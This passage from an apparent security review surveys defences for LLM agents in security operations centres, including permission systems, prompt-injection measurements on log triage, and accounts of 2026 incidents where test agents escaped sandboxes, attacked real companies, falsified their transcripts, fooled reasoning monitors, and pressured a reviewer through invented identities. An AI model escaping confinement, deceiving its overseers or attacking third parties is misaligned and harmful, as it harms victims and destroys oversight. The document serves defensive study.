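*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-layer graph called Agent-BOM. One layer holds lasting parts, such as models, tools and stored memory, and the other records what happened during a run, such as goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. An audit query finds a suspicious point, traces it back to its source, follows its effects forward and then checks details such as permissions and approvals. For the wrongful disconnection of LT-2041, such a query could link a planted log entry to a stored note, and that note to disconnections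 weeks later.

Li and colleagues staged four attacks, together covering ten major risks, in OpenClaw, a program for running agents. Agent-BOM reconstructed the chain of events in all four. This is weaker evidence than the 240 runs, because the researchers built the cases themselves and four are too few to estimate an error rate. Agent-BOM's graph also includes the model's goals and reasoning as evidence. Li and colleagues argue that without these, an auditor can't tell an authorised file deletion from one caused by planted text. As in any audit record, the graph should mark these entries as the agent's own statements.

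### What holds by construction

Some of these systems come with guarantees about the software's behaviour that hold whatever the model does. Each guarantee depends on something outside the software.

| System | Holds if the software is correct | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | No tool call runs outside the current policy, and permissions never grow without approval | A policy that fits the task; a careful approver |
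| AC4A | The agent reaches a listed resource only with a granted permission | Applications that correctly list what each call affects |
| SEAgent | No tool call completes a forbidden path | Correct labels; a policy for every dangerous path |
| CaMeL | A value that breaks a policy never reaches a tool | Policies that cover every sensitive argument |
| IsolateGPT | Applications run apart from one another | A hub model that plans correctly and recognises bad requests |
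| State-transfer records | Later changes to the records are detectable | Software that records every transfer |

The attack success rates are test measurements, even for systems that offer a guarantee. Progent guarantees that a policy won't expand without approval, but the software approved every expansion in the test that produced its 1.0% rate, so the guarantee gave no protection there. The low rate shows that GPT-4o wrote good policies for AgentDojo's tasks, but not that it would do so for incident response.

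SEAgent and Progent also have opposite defaults. SEAgent allows a tool call if no policy matches it, while Progent blocks a call if no rule allows it. If someone forgets to write a rule, Progent's users see a task fail, but SEAgent's users may notice nothing until an attack succeeds.

A perfect score on a small test does not rule out occasional failures. *Agent libOS*, which combines permissions, data labels and audit records, reports no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals in 119 checks for each. If these were independent random trials, the result would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.5% (3 ÷ 119). Even that estimate may be too low, because the designer chose the checks and only 42 runs used a real language model.

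A guarantee also applies only to actions that pass through the check. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) automatically analyzed the code of 67 agent projects and found 23,866 operations that might affect security, such as running commands or writing files. The analysis found a possible safeguard for only 12.88% of them. It can miss safeguards elsewhere in the system, and many of the operations may be harmless, so the rest are not necessarily vulnerable. But a company that adds Progent or AC4A to an existing agent has to find every operation that could bypass the check.

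### Who writes the policy

The researchers wrote SEAgent's and CaMeL's policies themselves, knowing which tools the benchmark used. A security team has to write policies for tools and incidents it has not seen yet. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that writing policies by hand is error-prone and that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on those policies.

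A model can do much of this work. Shi and colleagues tried several models as Progent's policy writer, and the attack success rate stayed below 5% with each of them. They think this is probably because the models have strong security skills. When a model writes the first policy, its only inputs are the list of tools and the user's request, which Shi and colleagues assume is honest. A triage agent that the SIEM starts overnight has no user request, so the model would have to write the policy from an alert that may contain text written by a stranger.

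A template the team writes in advance avoids this problem. The model could still adapt the template to the case if a solver like Progent's accepted only changes that narrow it. For example, the model could narrow "any workstation" to LT-2041 but could not add the payroll server.

Policy updates during a task are riskier than the initial policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* points out that planted text in a tool's result may lead the model to loosen the rules. Progent's solver detects such a change but can't determine whether the task needs it, so the approver must decide. AC4A also lets a model work out missing permissions, either for the user to confirm or for immediate use. Sharma and Grossman say that immediate use provides no security beyond a log of what the model granted.

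Labels need checking too. Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators label 80 tools separately. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.95 overall but only 0.77 on how sensitive each tool is. For example, the model rated a web-browsing tool as low-sensitivity, while the humans rated it as moderate. If someone made a similar error and labelled the disconnection tool as low-sensitivity, SEAgent's standard policies would never block it, and there would be no warning. A triage system has few tools, so a person can check every label in an afternoon.

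### Attacks adapted to the defence

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because real attackers can study the defence and change their approach. IsolateGPT let through only 0.82% of AgentDojo's attacks. But when Ji and colleagues planted instructions in documents that IsolateGPT's hub retrieved, 43–55% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the kind of harm. The rate was 3–6% when an individual application's environment received the documents instead. The hub had no comparable protection, and AgentDojo had not tested attacks that reached it through retrieved documents.

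Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of attack adapted to Progent. Two targeted the policy updates, and the third used an automated search for effective attack text. All three raised the attack success rate only slightly, even though the software again approved every expansion. This is encouraging, but Shi and colleagues designed Progent, and other people may be more likely to break it.

Outside researchers have tested CaMeL in this way. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new attacks and tried them on several defences with five models. With CaMeL, the attack success rate stayed below 7% for every model, for both the new attacks and those from the original benchmark. Without a defence, attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 35–50% of cases.

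SEAgent's 0% result was measured mostly on existing attack collections. Ji and colleagues assume that an attacker knows how the system works, but benchmark attacks do not use that knowledge. An attacker who did would probably look for a mislabelled tool or a dangerous path that no policy covers.

### Newer models and security tasks

Much of the evidence comes from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which date from 2024. Some experiments use newer models, such as GPT-5.4 in *AGENTCAP* and Claude Haiku 4.5 in *AutoDojo*, but stronger ones are now in use. The guarantees carry over to a new model because they do not rely on the model's behaviour, but completion rates and the quality of model-written policies have to be measured again.

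Newer models may also resist planted text better without added controls. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Shi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 6.8% without Progent and 0.5% with it. Progent blocked a similar share of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded as it did with GPT-4o, but there were far fewer of them. A team that already uses a resistant model therefore gains less from Progent, while any loss of usefulness may be just as large.

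Planted-text experiments do not measure the risk that more capable models will exceed their permissions without an attacker prompting them. Ji and colleagues assume that agents do so only when prompted by an attacker, which looks doubtful after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. Sharma and Grossman make the safer assumption that the agent is untrusted, but their demonstrations did not include a capable agent that tried to get around AC4A.

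The tasks are a bigger limitation for a security operations centre than the age of the models. In a typical AgentDojo task, a trusted user says what to do, and the planted text is a distraction. In triage, the suspicious text is the evidence the agent has to judge, so it can't ignore that text. *StepGuard* (2026) used a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, in which outside text sometimes contains instructions the agent should follow. This is closer to an incident where a supplier's email explains how to contain an intrusion, but the tasks still involve shopping, code projects on GitHub and daily life.

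AgentDojo mostly counts forbidden actions, such as a payment to an attacker. The triage system can also do harm with a permitted action, such as disconnecting a healthy laptop. Shi and colleagues excluded this kind of attack from Progent's scope. They removed two AgentDojo travel attacks in which planted text persuades the agent to choose a different, legitimate hotel, because the agent stays within its permissions whichever hotel it picks. *AGENTCAP* restored both attacks when it compared the systems.

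The hotel attacks in AgentDojo may be the most relevant ones for a security team. A wrong verdict about a laptop is the same kind of failure, because a rule about tool calls can't be used to determine which verdict is right. Tests on SOC data can measure how often planted text changes a verdict if they count wrong verdicts separately from forbidden tool calls.

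## Tests of AI components in security operations centres

Planted instructions are hard to filter out because a triage model has to judge text that attackers wrote, such as phishing emails and the strings inside malware files. Software that deleted everything resembling an instruction would also delete some of the evidence, and it could remove attacks quoted in genuine threat reports about prompt injection.

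Models also misjudge alerts that contain no planted text, so their ordinary error rate is the natural starting point.

### Errors without an attack on the model

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) replayed four days of company logs through a working SIEM. An agent received one alert at a time, searched the SIEM for related activity, and either dismissed the alert or passed it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to an attack.

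In a comparison of five common ways of organising such an agent, every design dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70.2%. The agents often took an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. When their searches for surrounding activity found no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own decision increased errors. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

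Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which one model proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third decides. AIDA records the evidence in an append-only ledger and requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It dismissed 3.1% of the attack alerts, about 7 of the 225. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the minimum, since attack alerts made up 18.0%.

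The improvement is large, but the test was narrow. All the attack alerts came from one scenario, and 220 of them came from two rules about failed web requests. An agent that dismisses one of these alerts hasn't necessarily missed the attack, because an analyst who sees another may find the rest.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) had AI models review security alerts from a simulated company of 200 people, and counted the attacks they missed as well as the alerts they closed. Detection software had already found 39 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite each removed about 90% of the false alarms. But Gemini 4 also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks, and flash-lite did so for 17, so analysts would never have seen those attacks.

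Canale then improved the detection software and limited which alerts the model could close. Ordinary software sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. Over three simulated two-day periods, the new system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. Gemini 4 passed the other 25 to analysts and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further periods, it failed to pass on 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its decisions.

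In the first three periods, Gemini 4 mistakenly closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack. Each attack had raised other alerts that stayed open, so no attack disappeared entirely. A SOC that groups related alerts into one incident could lose this protection if closing one alert closes the whole group.

### When attackers write for the model

Four studies measured how planted log text changes a model's conclusions or actions. Pandey and Bhujang tried 48 combinations of task, defence and type of planted text. Their test of GPT-4o-mini showed that summaries are easy to distort. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. Canale used another model to write the planted text, gave it the verdict and had it try again. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents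 that read cloud logs and run commands to fix problems.

| Study | What counts as success | Without added protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | The model calls an attack harmless, plays it down or advises against acting | 26.6% on average | 11.8% with the strongest defence |
| Karanjai and colleagues | The text hides activity, creates false alarms, leaks information or takes over the output | 83.4% on average | 8.4% with several layers of defence |
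| Canale, flash-lite | The model closes an attack case within eight attempts | 56% | 30% with limits on closing |
| Canale, Gemini 4 | The model closes an attack case within four attempts | 17% | 8% with limits on closing |
| Shah | The agent runs the planted command exactly as written | 0–86.2%, depending on the model | 0% for most models and 30.0% for one, when told not to run fixes |

These rates are not comparable because the studies define success differently and use different models. Canale's figures also exclude the cases the model had already closed without any planted text (19 of 46 for flash-lite and 4 of 28 for Gemini 4).

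If the 8.4% success rate that Karanjai and colleagues measured applied independently to each attempt, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 58% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attacks that gave the model obvious instructions rarely worked. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, they never changed a classification, while subtler text did so in up to 68% of cases. In Canale's test, fixed instructions made flash-lite close one case and Gemini 4 close none. The texts that worked in that test contained no instructions. They made the attacker's activity look routine, so a filter that searches for instructions would not catch them. A vendor's demonstration that a product resists obvious instructions is therefore little evidence that it resists subtler attacks.

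Canale's attacker saw every verdict, an advantage outsiders would rarely have. The model classified the activity as malicious in more than 80% of the attempts, so a SOC that kept these verdicts together could notice the repeated attempts.

Distorted summaries are harder to notice than summaries that explicitly label an attack benign. In one of Pandey and Bhujang's conditions, planted text distorted 96% of the summaries, but none explicitly labelled the attack benign, so a monitor that looked only for benign labels would have missed all the distorted ones.

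In Shah's test of agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, whereas Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials, and still in 30.0% when its instructions forbade fixes. An agent without permission to run commands could not have run them, whichever model it used.

Planted text also has to reach the model, and a SIEM may shorten a field, reformat it or leave it out of the alert. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON security conference, describes tests of which fields carry text through a production SIEM to the agents behind it. The published abstract gives no figures.

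### A pipeline that checks alerts before the model

Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, put a set of fixed checks inside the SIEM and a set of model-based checks after it. An alert passes through them as follows:

1. A decoder, the part of the SIEM that splits a log entry into fields, looks for known signs of prompt injection and copies any suspicious text into a separate field.
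2. A rule raises an alert about that text, and a script shortens or masks it.
3. A language model receives the cleaned alert and judges whether it still contains an injection.
4. If not, the model analyses the alert and proposes to block a network address, delete a file, stop a process or do nothing.
5. The model checks its own answer, including whether the action is on the approved list.

The fixed checks run before the SIEM combines events into larger alerts, so that combining them can't hide planted text. Blocked attempts go into a log that the SIEM reads, and analysts see them as high-priority alerts.

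The researchers tested the pipeline with Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model that they ran on their own hardware. They wrote 20 texts and planted them in synthetic alerts about events such as a cleared audit log or a changed user account. The fixed checks caught 3 of the 20, and the model-based checks caught 18. Of the two texts that the model-based checks missed, one overrode the model's instructions.

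With 20 cases, a measured rate of 90% is consistent with a true rate between about 68% and 99%. The study did not test the bare model, so some of the 18 texts might have failed against it anyway. Every text in the test set was an attack, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 20 out of 20. Gazani and colleagues tell the model not to block ordinary discussion of prompt injection, but they report no false-alarm rate. They also say the fixed checks add almost no delay, but give no measurements.

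In this design, the same model reads the attacker's text and decides whether it is an attack, so text that misleads the model in one task may also mislead it in the other. A larger test would not remove this weakness. Ordinary software could check more reliably than the model whether an action is on the approved list, but neither check would establish that blocking a particular address was justified.

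### An architecture with pass criteria but no results

In *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) argue that permissions designed for a personal assistant do not suit agents in banks and other financial firms. One analyst may ask the question, but the agent uses evidence that belongs to the firm, and its answer may affect what the firm must report to a regulator.

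The design ties all work to the organisation through a *Security Context*, a record that software creates whenever work begins. It lists the organisation, the user, the user's role, the permitted data and tools, and an expiry time. Every search, tool call, use of memory and report requires this record, and a request without one fails. A component may pass on a narrower version but never a broader one, and instructions in a prompt can't add permissions.

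SIEM alerts can start work in the system, and these requests carry a Security Context like any other. Agents can also query the SIEM or request a response through tools that check and log each call. The Security Context has a field for a user, so a team has to decide whose identity to enter when an alert starts work overnight.

Under this design, triage and summaries need no approval. Reversible containment needs an analyst's signature, and containment with side effects needs a named person's approval and a recorded reason. If closing an alert counts as triage, an agent may do it without approval, and although a closed alert is easy to reopen, nobody will reopen it unless they look at it again.

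Fatouros and colleagues set 13 pass criteria, listed here in four groups:

| Area | What the system must achieve to pass |
|---|---|
| Adaptability | No code changes for a new organisation; at least 95% of workflows completed from every starting point; a new model without changes to the agents; new extensions without a restart |
| Security | Every forbidden request refused and logged; every malformed tool call rejected and every executed call logged; a score of at least 0.9 (F1) for choosing the right level of approval |
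| Output | Complete references for at least 95% of findings; evidence for at least 90% of the claims in reports; analysts' corrections stored only in the permitted memory |
| Operation | The cause of a failed workflow found in under five minutes; regular status reports from every connection; 95% of scheduled jobs started within 30 seconds |

The researchers have specified six tasks with synthetic data but have not yet run the evaluation, so none of the criteria has a measured result.

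Some criteria are also easier to pass than they look. A finding counts as having complete references if the relevant fields are filled in, even if the references do not support it. A report could pass with one unsupported claim in ten. None of the 13 criteria measures how often planted text changes a verdict or how often the system dismisses a real attack.

### How analysts use AI reports

The best evidence on analysts comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), in which Banstola, Irving and colleagues deployed an agent in a university SOC to investigate alerts and draft reports. Its tools could only read data, so it could not close a ticket or disable an account. Two of the researchers worked in the SOC for over a year, and the study compares the agent's drafts with the final reports on 108 real tickets from six other analysts.

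Analysts used some or all of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%) and filed it word for word on 35. They kept its verdict and recommendation less often, on 72 tickets (67%) and 74 tickets (69%) respectively. On seven tickets, the agent labelled the activity malicious but the analyst labelled it benign. The researchers considered only one of these a clear error by the agent.

The analysts don't seem to have trusted the agent blindly. They deleted its proposed action on 34 tickets, but they never added one it had not proposed, including on the 38 tickets where it called the alert benign. Those 38 alerts may all have been harmless, but the study can't show whether they were, because nobody independently checked the verdicts. An attack that both the agent and the analyst missed would count as agreement.

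The agent also invented evidence once, naming a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool result. The draft presented the address like a real finding. The analyst discovered the error by asking where the address had come from.

Analysts used the agent on only three tickets in the month before it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and used it more afterwards. Software takes the screenshots, not the model. They are a simple form of provenance because an analyst can confirm a lookup without repeating it, but they do not show whether the lookup justifies the verdict.

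The participants were experienced and chose which tickets to give the agent, so newer analysts with less choice might check its work less. Habits can also change, and near the end one participant said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a similar change in another project, where analysts at first verified every AI suggestion by hand and later stepped in only when they thought it necessary. This saves time while the model is accurate, but fewer people are checking when an attacker finds text that manipulates it.

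The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence from outside security that people overlook problems an automated system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that overloaded SOC analysts rely too heavily on the severity scores that tools assign. But *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) finds few experiments on how the way a model's output is presented affects the decision to escalate an alert. An experiment that planted errors in AI summaries and counted how many analysts noticed them would fill much of this gap.

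### False closures and wrongful disconnections

The analytic part of the triage system does the most harm when it leads a person or an automation rule to close an alert about a real attack, and the agentic part when it disconnects a healthy computer. Canale simulated both errors, comparing a person who reviews every alert with a system that acts on the model's verdicts.

| | Person reviews every alert | System acts on the model's verdicts |
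|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain an attack | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews by analysts per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic containments per day | None | 16, including 2 of harmless activity |

Automatic containment was faster and needed far less work, but it contained 15 fewer attacks. A stricter rule requiring the model to report 95% confidence reduced wrongful containments only from 2 to 1.3 a day. The reviewer was also simulated, so the comparison leaves out mistakes a tired analyst would make.

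If an employee is wrongly disconnected, the team will usually hear about it within hours because the employee can't work. Nobody complains when an alert about a real attack is wrongly closed, and the attacker has reason to stay hidden. The official advice that people should approve high-impact actions clearly covers disconnecting a server, but a team may not think of closing an alert as an action.

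| Control | Against a false closure | Against a wrongful disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Little help, since the harmful output leaves by the permitted route | Keeps the alert's text away from the agentic part, but not a wrong verdict |
| Access control | Bars the model from closing high-risk alerts | Limits which computers the agent can disconnect, and how many |
| Provenance | Shows which verdicts depend on text from outsiders | Lets software require evidence that the attacker does not control |
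| Audit | Lets the team find and reopen wrongly closed alerts | Shows what led to the disconnection, and which others had the same cause |

Of the four controls, only access control directly prevents many false closures, and it does so only if the team treats closing an alert as an action that needs permission. The model can then recommend closing an alert, while an analyst or other software decides whether to close it. The team will probably let the model close low-risk alerts itself, because otherwise it gains little from having a model. Those closures have to be checked afterwards.

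Random checks find few of the alerts that were wrongly closed. Suppose the triage system closes 4,000 alerts a day and four of them concern real attacks. An analyst who reviews 200 randomly chosen closed alerts a day will find one of them about every five days. Provenance makes the search more efficient because the team can start with closures that relied on text from outsiders or, as the results of Tsegai and colleagues suggest, on searches that found nothing.

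Components that only read, such as the university's agent, still need these records. On 26 of the 108 tickets, analysts deleted the agent's stated uncertainty before filing the report. If one of those alerts later turned out to be an attack, an investigator would have to look for the uncertainty in the agent's stored transcript because the final report would not include it.

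## What incidents and product flaws show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. Detailed published accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face and an outside investigator show how several controls failed one after another, and how much of what happened could be established from the logs.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

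The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they worked in containers with ordinary tools such as a command line and Python, and had no direct internet access. They got software packages from Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which OpenAI ran inside its research network. Most of the agents used an internal research model trained to be persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible.

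The package store, JFrog's Artifactory, was the weak point in the isolation. It could reach the internet on the agents' behalf, and it had flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. Under Lampson's rule, OpenAI had to either confine Artifactory too or trust it, and OpenAI in effect trusted it.

Many of the containers also shared one Artifactory credential. From May, agents used it, without exploiting any flaw, to leave files for one another across containers that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

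OpenAI's monitoring detected some of this. On 27 June, a tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after Artifactory crashed, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it without the shared credential and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

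Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset could make a worker run code, and that the intruder then collected credentials and moved on to other internal systems. This was a weakness in Hugging Face's own setup, because software that processed untrusted files could reach credentials that gave much wider access.

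Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with a system much like the analytic part of the triage example. A language model sorts the company's security alerts, and the connections among several of them revealed the compromise. This is a success for AI triage, though Hugging Face does not state how many alerts the model handled or how many it wrongly dismissed. The attack took place largely over a weekend, so the first alerts may have waited for someone to read them. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

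### What the logs could settle

Investigators had three main bodies of evidence.

| Record | What it established | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's own logs, and agents' logs recovered from an outside server | About 17,600 actions over four and a half days; which customer datasets the agents read | At first, which model and which organisation were behind the attack |
| The main message board | More than 70,000 messages and files; who gave work to whom | Whether agents had altered any entries; what they exchanged elsewhere |
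| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs | The commands and written reasoning of most of the agents involved | The exact time of each action; whether every command shown was the one that ran |

When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents had attacked it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, a new alert led OpenAI's staff to examine files that its agents had stored with another company. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address. The companies could identify the attacker only by using both sets of logs.

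Hugging Face also relied on luck, because a more careful attacker would have left less evidence behind. According to its later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), responders recovered some of the agents' logs from a hijacked outside server while stopping the intrusion, and matched them to their own records. From this evidence, Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to cybersecurity tests.

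The outside investigation is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. To test how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although small parts of many transcripts were missing.

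The accounts differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for answers online. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many agents already considered their tasks impossible, so a genuine solution would not have helped them. METR's explanation draws on the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face did not have when it reconstructed the attack. Such reasoning can mislead, but here it fits what hundreds of agents wrote to one another and then did.

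The agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read them. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agent had arranged for at least one tool call to run a different command from the one displayed. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but it could not rule out subtler uses. OpenAI, by contrast, states that no manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different runs or different logs, and it is unclear from the published accounts which is the case. Either way, the transcripts needed to be checked against a second record.

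The transcripts also had only approximate start and end times, and no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the missing times in the time available, so METR estimated them itself and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A timestamp on each record takes only a few bytes and would have made this work unnecessary.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so no person could read all the material. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse them, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The analysis agents made mistakes that took a while to discover, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misreported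 something.

The commercial models that Hugging Face first tried for its analysis refused to process real attack commands, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to an outside provider. A SOC that plans to investigate with a hosted model should check beforehand that it will process real attack commands.

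METR's independence was limited. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, though METR said it knew of no important removal that the text didn't mention. The agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the ignored alert in June and the decision to resume testing in July.

### OpenAI's changes and California's lawsuit

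OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research containers and now requires microVMs for risky or untrusted code. It added the microVM requirement because agents used a published Linux kernel flaw on 19 July to get from a container to the host machine. Two separate layers now restrict the network, so one faulty service should no longer open a way out. OpenAI is also extending software that monitors models' written reasoning. Staff are expected to pause an activity if the monitor reports something severe and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

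OpenAI believes that this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It may be right, but it made that judgement after studying the incident. In June, an alert reached the right people and they let the run continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the monitor.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices. It calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

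The complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company then refused to give full details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports. If the case proceeds, the court may obtain records that METR did not see.

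### Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the review found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

In each case, the model was supposed to break into an invented company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was told that it had no internet access, but its instructions did not limit where it could look. The internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the tests, and nobody had tested whether it was closed. The models therefore did not have to break out, unlike OpenAI's agents.

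Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the invented one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

Anthropic had the transcripts of all three incidents all along, the earliest from April, but nobody had read them closely enough to notice what had happened. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. The complete records therefore did not work as a warning, but they made the later investigation possible.

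The first review was also incomplete because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed another group of runs with internet access. Anthropic later reported that these runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reading the 9.2 million flagged in the first, and found no further case of similar severity.

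In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models wrote that they believed everything was simulated. It now considers that claim too strong. Staff reran Mythos 5 from points midway through its transcript, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so its written belief in a simulation apparently did not reliably show why it had acted.

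When Anthropic restarted the internal research model from points in its transcript, the model continued the attack in most runs. The most reassuring finding in the first account, that the model stopped on its own, may therefore have been due to chance.

The changes in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) include closer monitoring, better-protected test environments and requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the old incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. One that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. OpenAI's plans depend partly on monitors of that second kind, which could fail in the same way.

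### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused.

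No agent escaped its virtual machine or tried to attack AISI's own systems. But AISI had not limited what agents could do with the connection, and it had no monitoring designed for the exercise. Its general security tools detected unusual data leaving the network on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert.

AISI had transcripts of every run, which was important because the agent had edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. Those edits could have misled visitors to the project's page. The transcripts did not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

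AISI is now adding detailed network controls and live monitoring to these exercises, and staff must justify internet access each time. It acknowledges that it accepted open access for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit the decision soon enough. A SOC could make the same mistake by upgrading the triage agent to a more capable model while leaving its permissions and network rules unchanged.

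### Stolen tokens at Salesloft

The laboratories' incidents involved unusually capable agents without their normal safeguards. Three cases from 2025 involved ordinary business products and needed no such capability.

Drift, sold by Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on a business's website. Customers connected it to other services, often Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Drift held OAuth tokens that let it read those records whenever it needed to.

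In August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. Google's threat researchers dated the thefts to between 8 and 18 August and found that the attacker searched the exported data for more passwords and keys. The failure was in standing credentials that worked for anyone who had them and gave access to far more than one conversation required, not in Drift's AI.

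The attacker deleted the export jobs afterwards, but according to Google, this did not affect the underlying logs, so customers could still work out what had been stolen. Cloudflare, one of the companies affected, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen support records and replaced them. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google widened its warning to every service connected to Drift because the thefts had extended beyond Salesforce.

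A stolen token would have been useless by itself if each token had been tied to a cryptographic key stored elsewhere. A SOC can learn more from the customers' position. Their own systems were sound, but a supplier's agent had lasting access to their data, and they depended on the supplier to protect it.

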